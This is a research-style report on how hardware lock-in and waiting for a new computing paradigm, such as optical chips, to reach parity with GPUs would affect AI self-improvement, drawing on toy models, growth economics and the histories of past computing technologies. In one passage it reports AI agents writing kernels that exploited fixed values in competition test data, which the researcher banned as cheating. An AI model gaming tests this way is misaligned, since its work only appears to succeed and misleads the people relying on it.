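Whole research programs can depend on hardware much as a single circuit can. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker coined the title term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard way to train a network. But these networks consist largely of matrix multiplication, and the general-purpose processors of the time were bad at it because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory.

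Deep networks became practical only after researchers repurposed GPUs designed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

If Hooker is right, some of the progress in AI methods is really progress in using GPUs, and part of it would be lost on a machine with different strengths. Hooker also describes a method that suits GPUs poorly, the capsule network, which is an image-recognition design with unusual operations. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which chip designers had optimized for matrix multiplication. An AI that tests its ideas on GPUs could discard many more methods because they run slowly on GPUs, including those that an optical computer would run best.

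This evidence is limited because, as Hooker acknowledges, it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and capsule networks may have had other weaknesses. Gains can also carry over very well. Decades of GPU improvements made for video games turned out to be useful for AI, because graphics and neural networks both need large amounts of simple arithmetic done in parallel. Hooker calls this unplanned benefit a fluke, but a new machine that happened to share the right operation with GPUs could benefit in the same way.

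Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, later measured part of the problem in *The Grand Illusion* (2023). They ran about 60 functions from each of three popular AI software libraries on a GPU and a TPU. Of the functions from PyTorch, a library that many AI researchers use, 8% failed at least partly on the GPU and 44% on the TPU. Among those that ran on both, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. These were short tests of single functions, so fixed start-up time may explain some of the slowdown. Still, GPUs and TPUs are both digital chips that specialize in matrix multiplication, and an optical computer would differ from a GPU much more than a TPU does.

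The same tests give a reason for optimism. JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, had failure rates of only 2% on the GPU and 3% on the TPU, so poor transfer between these two chips was largely due to how people had written the software. However, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could still hold back whole methods such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

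### Making gains portable

Engineers have long tried to keep software from depending on one chip. Programmers can describe what a calculation should do in a specialized language and leave a compiler to work out how a particular chip should do it. Many compilers also try different ways of dividing up the work and keep the fastest. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) gives Halide and TVM as examples. Standard interfaces help too. If a new chip supports the operations in PyTorch, people can run existing AI models on it without rewriting them.

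Somebody still has to write fast code for each of those operations, and *AccelOpt* (2025) describes this as a problem for every new AI chip that enters production. AI systems now do a growing share of the work. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes TritorX, a system that writes PyTorch operations for Meta's own chips and has produced 481 that passed all of their tests. TritorX can also test code on a simulator of future chips, so some of the software could be ready before the hardware exists. *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) used one pair of AI agents to write code for both NVIDIA and Intel chips. The gain over NVIDIA's own well-tuned software was about 2%, while on an Intel chip the agents' code ran about five times as fast as standard PyTorch, though the two tests measured different things.

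An AI's skill at programming one chip may not carry over to another, even when both can be programmed in the same language. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write the same 110 operations for six kinds of chip in Triton, a language that works on all of them. AutoKernel, an agent specialized for this work, succeeded on 87% of the operations on an NVIDIA chip but only 25% on one from Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code, a general coding agent, succeeded on between 83% and 96% on all six.

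The strength of the underlying model seems to have mattered more than specialization to how well these agents transferred between chips, which supports the view that general ability transfers best. AutoKernel ran on GLM-5.0, a weaker model than the Claude Opus 4.6 behind Claude Code, so its poor transfer may not be due to specialization. When Zang and colleagues ran Claude Code on a small Qwen model, it fell from 80% on NVIDIA to 23% on Iluvatar, while another specialized agent running on Opus 4.6 never fell below 80%. Even with Opus 4.6, Claude Code needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on the other five chips as on NVIDIA's, and on one of them its code was correct but very slow.

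In September 2026, Byonggon Chun tested how well AI agents could do on a chip they had hardly seen, an AI chip from FuriosaAI whose programming language was new and sparsely documented (*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*). The agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, summarized the manual, measured the chip with small test programs and wrote down rules about what its compiler would accept. In 12 days they made three kernels an average of 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Each kernel took at most 1.25 times the estimated minimum time needed just to move its data. That closeness to the minimum is more impressive than the speedup, because some of the official versions were very slow.

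The agents' rules also give a rare measure of how much know-how survives a change. Partway through, the organizers of the competition that supplied the chip released a new version of its programming tools. Of the agents' 141 rules, 78 passed a recheck, 16 needed rewriting and 2 needed removing. The agents could not check the other 45. So about a fifth of the rules they could check needed changing after a software update, even though the chip stayed the same.

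Chun also ran into a software version of Thompson's problem. The agents proposed kernels that skipped some calculations by relying on values that happened to be fixed in the competition's test data. Chun accepted these kernels at first but later banned them as cheating. Most would have failed once the organizers varied the data.

This is good evidence that general ability lets an AI acquire new know-how quickly, and Sankaralingam's work on chip design with general-purpose models supports this too. It is weaker evidence that work on new hardware makes the AI itself more capable, because Chun's system kept what it learned in written notes. These helped later agents with the same chip but did not change the underlying models.

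All of these chips are also digital and much more like a GPU than an optical computer would be. An optical computer that multiplied matrices could still support the standard PyTorch operations, and many existing models and training methods would then work on it. But its designers would be making it imitate a GPU, and might not make use of whatever else light does well.

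## How does waiting for parity change the growth of capability?

How long the optical computer takes to reach parity with the GPU depends on how far behind it starts and how much faster it improves. A toy model, made up for this report, shows how.

Let a GPU's performance per dollar be 1 today and grow at a rate g. The optical computer starts at a fraction p of that and grows at a rate h. After t years, their performance is:

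GPU: e^(gt)

Optical computer: p × e^(ht)

The AI runs on whichever machine is better, so its usable capability is the larger of these two numbers. They are equal after

t = ln(1/p) / (h − g)

years. If h is no larger than g, the optical computer never catches up.

Suppose optical computers start out a thousand times worse than GPUs, or about ten doublings behind. If GPUs double in performance every two years and optical computers double every year, optical computers gain half a doubling a year on GPUs and catch up in about 20 years.

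| Case | GPU doubles every | Optical computer doubles every | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 years | 1 year | about 20 years |
| GPUs stop improving | – | 1 year | about 10 years |
| AI speeds up work on both tenfold | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | about 2 years |
| AI speeds up work on GPUs alone threefold | 8 months | 1 year | never |

Until parity, usable capability depends on GPUs alone. In the starting case, capability doubles every two years for 20 years, then every year. If GPUs have stopped improving, capability stays flat for ten years, however well the work on optics is going.

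The wait is more sensitive to the growth rates than to the size of the gap. In the starting case, reducing the gap from a thousandfold to a hundredfold would shorten the wait from 20 years to 13. But if optical computers doubled every 18 months instead of every 12, closing the thousandfold gap would take 60 years. Improvements that help both machines equally, such as a training method that needs less data, add the same amount to g and h and leave the wait unchanged.

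### When AI mainly improves the incumbent

The last row of the table is a real possibility, because an AI will probably be best at improving the kind of machine that it and its developers already know. Even if AI made GPUs improve only 1.5 times as fast and did nothing for optics, the wait would double to 40 years. If it made GPUs improve twice as fast, parity would never come.

If optics progresses at the same pace either way, faster progress on GPUs can only raise the AI's usable capability, even though it delays parity by raising the performance that optics must match. The AI ends up less capable only if the work on GPUs takes money or computing power away from optics, or if the optical computer's backers give up as the performance they must match keeps rising.

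Usable capability stops growing for a time if GPUs reach their limit before the optical computer overtakes them. Suppose GPUs can improve 200-fold, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the energy efficiency of chips of the present kind. At one doubling every two years, they reach that limit after about 15 years. The optical computer overtakes them after 17.6 years, so usable capability is flat for a little over two years. If AI triples the speed of work on GPUs, they reach the limit after five years, but the optical computer still overtakes them after 17.6 years, so the flat period lasts twelve and a half years.

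Better GPUs could also shorten the wait by helping the AI design optical computers faster. Suppose research on both machines speeds up in proportion to usable capability. GPUs still improve a thousandfold before the optical computer catches up, as in the starting case, but the wait falls from 20 years to a little under three. This assumption is very generous, because it means an AI twice as capable can get a new optical chip designed, made and tested in half the time.

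### When each generation takes a fixed time

Factories and laboratories may speed up much less than design does. Suppose GPUs have stopped improving, and each generation of optical computers takes at least a year to make and test, however quickly the AI designs it. If each generation doubles performance, closing a thousandfold gap with GPUs takes at least ten years. If each improves it tenfold, closing the gap takes at least three years.

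| Time per generation | If each generation doubles performance | If each generation is ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 9 months |
| 1 year | 10 years | 3 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 9 years |

The delays in existing feedback loops cover this whole range and more. Training a new AI model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years, but Forethought notes that fine-tuning an existing model can take only days. A chip factory can often start printing a new design from a company such as Nvidia without delay, but if ASML improves the lithography machines that print patterns on chips, the new machines must first be built and installed. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives even wider extremes. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds, while designing a successor to today's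 most advanced lithography takes decades.

An optical chip that existing factories could make might therefore have a generation time of about a year. One that needed new materials and new manufacturing machines could take much longer per generation, at least for the first few.

Forethought expects AI to automate the quick steps first and the resulting progress to help shorten the slow ones, so it does not expect the slowest steps to determine the overall pace. It also considers basic materials science a small part of what drives progress in chips. That is reasonable for improvements to silicon, but materials science could be a large part of the work on an optical computer.

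Even when faster thinking can't shorten a generation, it can increase the gain that generation brings. An AI that does a century of design work in the year before the next prototype might achieve a tenfold gain where human engineers would have achieved a doubling. How often this works depends on how much a designer can learn without building anything. If the main problem is an unknown property of a material, more thinking may add little until the test results arrive.

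### Benefits before parity

The toy model assumes that the optical computer is useless until it matches the GPU at everything. But an optical device might take over one operation long before an optical computer could replace a GPU. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the benefit. If a device does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

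1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the device is 100 times faster at 30% of the AI's work. A job that used to take 100 hours still needs 70 hours on the GPU, but the other 30 hours shrink to 0.3. The job now takes 70.3 hours, so it runs 1.42 times as fast.

That would be a substantial gain, and it could come years before parity, but it would be hard to repeat. A device only ten times faster than the GPU, doing the same 30% of the work, would increase the overall speed by a factor of 1.37, and an infinitely fast one would increase it by 1.43. To keep making the AI faster, the device has to take over more of the work. A device 100 times faster than the GPU would double the overall speed if it did half the work, and raise it ninefold if it did 90%.

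The calculation also leaves out the time needed to move data between the two machines. If this added 10 hours to the job, the speedup would fall to 1.25. If it added 30 hours, the AI would be better off without the device.

The economists Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model every task is essential, so the scarcest tasks limit total production, which stays finite even if the output of some other tasks is infinite. Automation makes growth accelerate in the model, but slowly. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. AI research may have fewer tasks that resist automation than the economy as a whole, but the model still shows how a large gain on some tasks can have a small effect on the total.

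An early optical computer could also help develop the next one, for example if it simulated light better than a GPU could. Gains in optics would then lead to further gains before parity. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* describes a similar process in a small, fully automated sector of robots and factories. The sector starts with supplies from the rest of the economy, reinvests everything it produces, and comes to dominate the economy once it is large enough. But the robots can build more robots from the start, while an optical computer that multiplies numbers at a thousandth of a GPU's value has nothing comparable to reinvest.

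### Paying for the new technology before it pays off

The toy model also ignores the resources that progress on optics requires. The economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg accounted for such resources in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), which models general-purpose technologies. These are technologies that a large part of the economy can use, such as the steam engine, electricity and microelectronics.

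In their model, a new general-purpose technology is more productive than the old one, but only once enough components exist to go with it. Electricity, for example, needed motors and suitable factories. Workers move from production into research to develop these components, and producers keep using the old technology in the meantime. Output therefore grows slowly or even falls. Once there are enough components, producers switch and growth speeds up. Then another general-purpose technology arrives and the cycle repeats.

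The switch resembles waiting for parity, since producers hold off until the new technology and its components are worth more to them than the old. The slowdown here comes from taking resources away from production, whereas in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model an expert who switches loses output through inexperience.

An AI with limited computing power for research would face the same trade-off. Suppose it can either double GPU performance every year or double the optical computer's performance every six months. If it works only on optics, its usable capability doesn't change for five years, then doubles every six months. In year ten, it overtakes an AI that worked only on GPUs, or a little before year nine if GPUs stop improving after a 200-fold gain.

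But the AI could sometimes reach parity sooner by improving GPUs first. If doubling GPU performance also doubled the speed of research, the AI could spend its first year on GPUs and reach parity after three and three-quarter years instead of five, even though the optical computer would have eleven doublings to make up instead of ten. If factories need a year for each optical generation however fast the research goes, though, every year spent on GPUs first delays parity by at least a year. It could make sense to start the slow physical work early and leave most of the design work until the AI is better at it.

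Economists disagree about how general Helpman and Trajtenberg's slowdown is. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey point out in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that economists built the early models of this kind to explain slowdowns and relied on unrealistic assumptions to produce them. In these models, only one general-purpose technology exists at a time, and everyone recognizes it on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life. In a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey, several such technologies overlap and nobody can foresee how they will turn out. Their effects often cancel out, so the arrival of a new one has no consistent effect on growth.

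The historical record is mixed too. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found a productivity slowdown in both the electricity and information technology eras, and a stronger one in the information technology era. Bekar and colleagues reply that railways, iron steamships and lasers show no clear pattern of a slowdown followed by a surge.

Their criticism applies more to the economy as a whole than to the optical computer. An economy can keep growing through its other technologies while one of them catches up. An AI whose GPUs and software had both reached their limits could become more capable only by adding chips. But if software or chip production were still improving, the wait might have little visible effect on the AI's overall capability.

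Gradual adoption could also replace one long wait with several shorter ones. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* presents a second model, in which industries adopt a new technology at different times, with the transistor as the example. Each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes at the end. An optical device that took over one operation after another might affect an AI's progress in a similar way.

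### Does a minimum generation time rule out an explosion?

In a common model of self-improvement, capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of its current level. If the power is 1, growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a particular date. Few people expect this to actually happen, since some limit would stop it first, but the model could describe real progress for a while.

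In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord objects that such equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in rounds. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. If this is never less than a year, at most ten rounds fit into ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability after ten years must be finite. The same reasoning works for any date and any fixed minimum, so a minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote no matter how much each round achieves.

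Waiting for parity doesn't rule out growth faster than exponential. If each yearly round squares an AI's capability, a system that starts at 2 reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in four years. The time capability takes to double shrinks towards zero, even though each generation still takes a year.

Capability can have a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and capability grows without limit over those rounds. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. Ord shows that capability can then become infinite even if every round adds the same small amount. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't shorten fast enough, because their total eventually exceeds any number of years.

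A round of self-improvement runs from one improvement in the designer to the next, so waiting for parity makes rounds longer. If an optical computer needs ten one-year generations to match a GPU that no longer improves, the designer gains nothing from any of them until parity, so all ten count as one round of at least ten years.

### Solomonoff's series with a change of paradigm

Solomonoff's example shows how waiting for parity changes the growth of capability. In Ord's simplified version, AIs double the speed of their own computers in two years, then one year, then six months and so on, with the total time approaching four years.

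The original model is a little different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote two equations, where c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, R is annual spending on AI researchers, so the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second equation, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so the cost of computing halves every four years if the community stays at its original size. If annual spending could buy the equivalent of the entire human community at the starting price, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

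Solomonoff saw that the weak point was the assumption that costs would keep falling. He wrote that they had fallen so far "only because of radically new technologies", from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The equations include no period in which a new technology is worse than the old one, so they in effect assume that each replacement is ready when the computers need it.

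Adding such a period to the simplified series delays the asymptote but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose the old hardware reaches its limit after three doublings, when the AIs are eight times as fast as at the start, and the new hardware is ten doublings behind. Each of these ten doublings takes three months, because the AIs get no faster until the new hardware catches up, so the wait lasts two and a half years. The asymptote then comes after six and a half years instead of four. The wait would have been 20 years if the old hardware had reached its limit before the first doubling, and about a week if it had reached its limit after ten.

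An early change of paradigm therefore causes a much longer delay than a late one, if faster AIs can shorten every part of the work. But if each hardware generation takes at least three months and brings one doubling, closing a gap of ten doublings takes at least two and a half years, even for an AI a thousand times as fast. Capability then has no vertical asymptote, with or without a change of paradigm.

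Ord considers such a floor on the length of each round particularly likely. He suggests that growth might be exponential at first, while humans do the research, then faster than exponential as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a higher rate than at first, and later flatten out near some ceiling. One ceiling he lists is the limit of a hardware paradigm, since even the best possible silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing. A new paradigm could raise that ceiling, but only after it caught up with the old one.

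Measurements taken before the old hardware reaches its limit give little warning of this. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards an asymptote without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. An AI could improve faster every month on GPUs and still face a ten-year wait for parity once GPUs reached their limit.

### A series of paradigms

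Long-run growth depends on how quickly one paradigm follows another. The toy model can cover this if each paradigm eventually makes AI a thousand times more capable than the last one did. The time for each paradigm runs from the end of the previous thousandfold gain to the end of its own, so it includes finding the new paradigm, waiting for parity and improving the new machine afterwards.

| Years each paradigm takes | Paradigms completed by year 30 | Growth in the long run |
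|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 80… | 2 | Polynomial |
| 10, 10, 10, 10… | 3 | Exponential, doubling about every year |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5… | 10 | Faster than exponential, with no asymptote |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, then 1 each | 15 | Exponential, a thousandfold every year |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25… | No limit by year 20 | Vertical asymptote at year 20 |

If every paradigm takes ten years, the waits don't prevent exponential growth over the long run. A thousandfold gain every ten years means capability doubles about once a year on average. That average wouldn't fall over time, though the path could be very uneven, with years of no improvement followed by rapid gains, and there might be a sudden jump around parity.

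If each paradigm takes twice as long as the last, capability still grows without limit, but its doubling time lengthens. The average doubling takes one year during the first paradigm, two during the second and four during the third. After k paradigms, 10 × (2^k − 1) years have passed and capability has risen by a factor of 1,000^k. Capability after t years is therefore roughly (1 + t/10)^10 times its starting level. This is polynomial growth, which any exponential growth, however slow, eventually overtakes.

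Whether the intervals grow or shrink depends on how quickly the AI's ability increases relative to the difficulty of the next paradigm. Suppose an AI that is 1,000 times more capable does research 1,000 times as fast. If the next paradigm takes 2,000 times as much research as the last, the interval doubles. If it takes 1,000 times as much, the interval stays the same, and if it takes 500 times as much, the interval halves. A similar comparison determines whether software progress speeds up, but hardware also takes time to manufacture and test, which sets a minimum interval.

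The supply of paradigms could also run out. In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, as Bekar and colleagues describe it, growth slows and eventually stops if no new general-purpose technologies arrive, even though researchers keep improving the existing ones, and it picks up again when new ones appear. In a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, new technologies keep arriving but each adds less than the last, so growth falls towards zero. Bekar and colleagues think the historical evidence contradicts the assumption that each technology adds less, but it could become true of computing hardware as it approaches physical limits.

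Those limits make the very long run less important than the table suggests. The energy efficiency of AI chips in early 2025 was about 6.5 orders of magnitude short of Landauer's limit, which leaves room for two successive 1,000-fold gains unless reversible computing turns out to be practical. The first gain would take ten years whether progress was slowing, steady or speeding up. The two together would take 30 years if the second took twice as long as the first, 20 years if it took the same time, and 15 years if it took half as long.

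## How long have new computing technologies taken to catch up?

The thousandfold gap between GPUs and the optical computer was an assumption. Real challengers to silicon have often started ahead in one respect and far behind in another. For example, a single device may beat a silicon transistor in the laboratory even though nobody can make a useful computer out of thousands of them. Getting from the device to a competitive product has sometimes taken two or three decades. In other cases, silicon improved so much in the meantime that the challengers' developers gave up.

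### Do newcomers usually start behind?

In the usual story, a technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first and then quickly. In this account, a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. The business scholar Clayton Christensen added that the new technology survives its early years because some customers buy it for another quality, such as small size.

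The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that this story often does not hold. Their *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and rival technologies sometimes crossed several times or never crossed at all. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), they extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets and looked for cases in which a new technology overtook the leading one on the market's main measure of performance, such as resolution for monitors. Only 8% of these cases involved a company new to the market whose technology had started out worse.

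The 8% figure leaves out technologies that started behind but came from established companies, and those that never caught up, so the share of new technologies that started behind could be higher. The figure is good evidence against the idea that outsiders usually win from behind, but weak evidence against the premise that new hardware starts out worse.

Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then regained it after almost 20 years with one large improvement. If an optical computer developed like this, it might make no progress for a decade and then improve tenfold, and its backers might well give up too early. The toy model, which assumes smooth growth, would predict the date of parity poorly. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared a model that allows for such waits and jumps with smoother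 ones, including Moore's law.

Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click* summarizes work by Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, who found that the speed of a switch depends on the other technologies that the two competitors rely on, as well as on the competitors themselves. An optical computer would need suitable memory, packaging and software, and improvements in any of these might also extend the life of the GPU.

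### IBM's superconducting computers

IBM tried twice to build computers from superconductors, which carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. The first attempt used the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field of one superconducting wire stops another from superconducting. About 100 people at IBM were working on it by the end of 1956, according to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012). Transistors were still too unreliable to be considered for memory, while an early cryotron memory cell was about 100 times faster than the magnetic memory of the day. But IBM never learned to manufacture cryotron circuits reliably, and in 1962 its researchers found that some cryotrons were up to 100 times slower than expected. The project ended in 1965.

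The second attempt used the Josephson junction, two superconductors with a very thin insulating layer between them. In 1966, Juri Matisoo of IBM published measurements of a junction that switched in less than a nanosecond. By the early 1980s, IBM's project employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year, a quarter of it paid by the US National Security Agency, according to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016).

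Josephson junctions were fast. In test circuits from the late 1970s, a signal passed through each logic gate in as little as 13 trillionths of a second. Gallagher and colleagues compare this speed to that of silicon chips of the 90-nanometer generation, which arrived in the early 2000s. The advantage of a complete Josephson computer was less certain. In 1980, an IBM committee under Emerson Pugh tried to predict how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years, and estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. Later that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the project, but a new manager, Joseph Logue, got two years to show that it could work.

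The team made good progress in that time. Its most complex test sent signals through several chips and completed a cycle every 3.7 nanoseconds, close to the target. The memory wasn't ready, so the team substituted a length of wire that delayed the signal by a nanosecond. A production line in East Fishkill, New York, met most of its tolerance targets by mid-1983, which proved wrong the critics who thought nobody could manufacture the junctions precisely enough. But the fast cache memory never worked, and gates that occasionally failed to reset limited the speed of the whole machine.

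IBM canceled the project on September 23, 1983. By then it expected a Josephson computer to be only about three times as fast as silicon at launch, with the lead likely to shrink. If silicon doubled in speed every two years, a threefold lead would last just over three years. A Japanese government program continued until 1989 and came to the same conclusion. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a Josephson memory chip of the size IBM had wanted, but IBM already had a slightly larger silicon chip that was very fast and worked at room temperature.

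This is strong evidence that a promising technology can fail because the one it must beat keeps improving, but silicon still had decades of improvement left in 1983. An AI that turned to new hardware only after silicon had stopped improving would not face this problem, though it might misjudge when silicon was about to stop. IBM began the project partly because it underestimated how far engineers could shrink silicon circuits without overheating them. The IBM physicist Robert Keyes, whom Mody quotes, concluded that a technology's limits "must be discovered by expensive experience".

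### Carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon a nanometer or two wide, can replace silicon as the material that carries current in a transistor. Researchers described a room-temperature nanotube transistor in 1998. In 2023, a team at Peking University reported nanotube transistors that outperformed silicon transistors of the 10-nanometer generation.

Nanotube processors are much further behind. *Carbon nanotube computer* (Shulaker, Hills and Patil, 2013) described a machine with 178 transistors. According to Physics Today, it had a single instruction, worked on one bit at a time and ran at 1 kHz. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) described a 16-bit chip with 14,702 transistors, a number that silicon microprocessors passed in the 1970s. The chip could run ordinary compiled programs.

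Between those two machines, the number of transistors doubled about every 11 months, compared with about every two years for silicon. But large silicon chips already had more than 10 billion transistors by 2019, so at these rates nanotube chips would have needed over 30 years to catch up. The pace did not last. Peking University (2024) announced the first nanotube chip designed specifically for the matrix operations of AI, and it had only 3,000 transistors. Transistor counts are a crude measure, especially for chips with different purposes, but by this measure the gap was growing again.

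Press reports made the 2024 nanotube chip look much better than it was. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* gives its power as 295 microwatts and its efficiency as a trillion operations per second per watt. *Carbon-based transistors instead of silicon*, a mailing-list post, calls it nearly 1,700 times more energy-efficient than Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip that does 4 trillion operations per second on 2 watts. On these figures, Google's chip is twice as efficient and about 13,600 times as fast. The 1,700 seems to come from dividing half a watt, which Google's chip needs for each trillion operations per second, by the nanotube chip's total power of 295 microwatts. That calculation assumes the nanotube chip also does a trillion operations per second.

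The 2019 processor is more informative, because it shows a design change replacing years of work on materials. Every batch of nanotubes contains some that behave like metal and never switch off properly. Hills and colleagues calculated that a chip with a million logic gates would need nanotubes that were 99.999999% pure. The best available were 99.99% pure, which meant 10,000 times too many metallic ones. The team noticed that metallic nanotubes do much more harm when certain types of gate feed into each other, so it made the design software avoid those combinations. This made the available nanotubes good enough, while adding at most 10% to energy use, 10% to delay and 20% to area.

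Manufacturing has been slower. In 2018 the American chipmaker SkyWater began working with MIT to bring nanotubes into a commercial factory, in a $61 million program funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Two years later, I-Connect007's *SkyWater and MIT Begin Second Phase of DARPA-funded 3DSoC Program* quoted Max Shulaker, who had led the work on both nanotube computers, telling the industry to prepare product roadmaps. The resulting chip came in December 2025, with nanotube transistors and a new type of memory stacked on top of ordinary silicon circuits. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), it had four times the computing throughput of a silicon design with the same type of memory and the same area. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) claims speed gains of an order of magnitude.

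Neither page compares the chip with a GPU, and SkyWater's 90- and 130-nanometer processes are about two decades behind the leading ones. The nanotube transistors performed about as well as the silicon ones. The gain came from stacking, which is possible because factories can add nanotubes at temperatures too low to damage the silicon underneath. So nanotubes may become useful as an addition to silicon long before they could replace it. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review that favors nanotubes, still lists purity, unreliable electrical contacts and transistors whose behavior drifts with heat and voltage as barriers to selling them.

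### Successes within silicon

Even technologies that still use silicon have taken decades to reach mass production. A FinFET is a silicon transistor whose channel stands up like a fin, so the gate controls it from three sides and less current leaks through. Researchers at Hitachi described an early version in 1989, and Intel began mass production in 2011. Catching up took only part of those 22 years. For much of that time there was little reason to switch, because flat transistors were simpler to make and worked well enough until leakage became a serious problem.

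Extreme-ultraviolet lithography had a harder start. It prints circuits with light of a 13.5-nanometer wavelength, compared with 193 nanometers in older machines. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first images in 1986, but chipmakers didn't begin volume production with it until about 2019. For years the light sources were too weak to print wafers quickly enough. Meanwhile, factories got finer patterns out of the old machines by exposing the same layer several times, so the new technology also had to catch up with one that was still improving. But the old method became more expensive with each extra exposure, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC wanted a replacement badly enough to help ASML pay for it.

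Both technologies also had an advantage over a Josephson computer because each replaced just one part of an existing system. The chips still ran the same software, and most of the factory stayed the same. Similarly, an optical device that fits into a GPU system would probably have an easier path than an optical computer that has to replace everything.

### GPUs developed in another market

GPUs are an exception to the long wait, at least in AI. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained neural networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. Three years later, a network trained on two gaming GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led much of the field to switch to GPUs.

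When AI researchers first tried GPUs, the chips were already at least as good as the established ones for this kind of work. People who bought video games had paid for years of development, and the chips had been useful to them from the start. GPUs therefore fit Christensen's account better than most of Sood and Tellis's cases do. Their history also suggests a way around impatient backers. If optical chips earned money in some other use, such as carrying data between computers, their makers could keep improving them for years before they were useful for AI.

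An AI could deliberately look for such uses. But a market only helps if its customers want the same improvements that computing needs, as gamers happened to with GPUs. Customers for optical data links may not care how well the hardware can multiply numbers using light.

### The candidates in 2025 and 2026

Silicon chips are still improving. Chen (2026), in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*, reports that IBM presented a stacked transistor design in June 2026 that the company says will allow at least another decade of shrinking. Greene (2026), in *IBM creates world's first sub-1nm computer chip*, reports that it performs 50% better and uses 70% less energy than the current generation. A rival technology with a tenfold energy advantage over current chips would have about a threefold advantage over this one.

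The same month, the research center imec, ASML and TSMC showed transistors made from materials a few atoms thick, built on a full-size wafer with standard production tools. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94% of the transistors worked. That is impressive for a new material but far too low for a processor. If failures were independent, only about 0.2% of circuits with 100 such transistors would work.

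More radical alternatives to the GPU have also produced real results, though the comparisons tend to be flattering.

**Photonic computing** is the closest thing to the imaginary optical computer. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor from the company Lightmatter that multiplies matrices with light and does the rest on electronic chips in the same package. It ran standard networks for images, text and Atari games at close to normal accuracy, and did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, is rated at nearly 1,000 trillion on 700 watts, so it is about 15 times as fast and 1.7 times as energy-efficient. These are peak figures and don't account for price, but the gap in efficiency is far smaller than a thousandfold.

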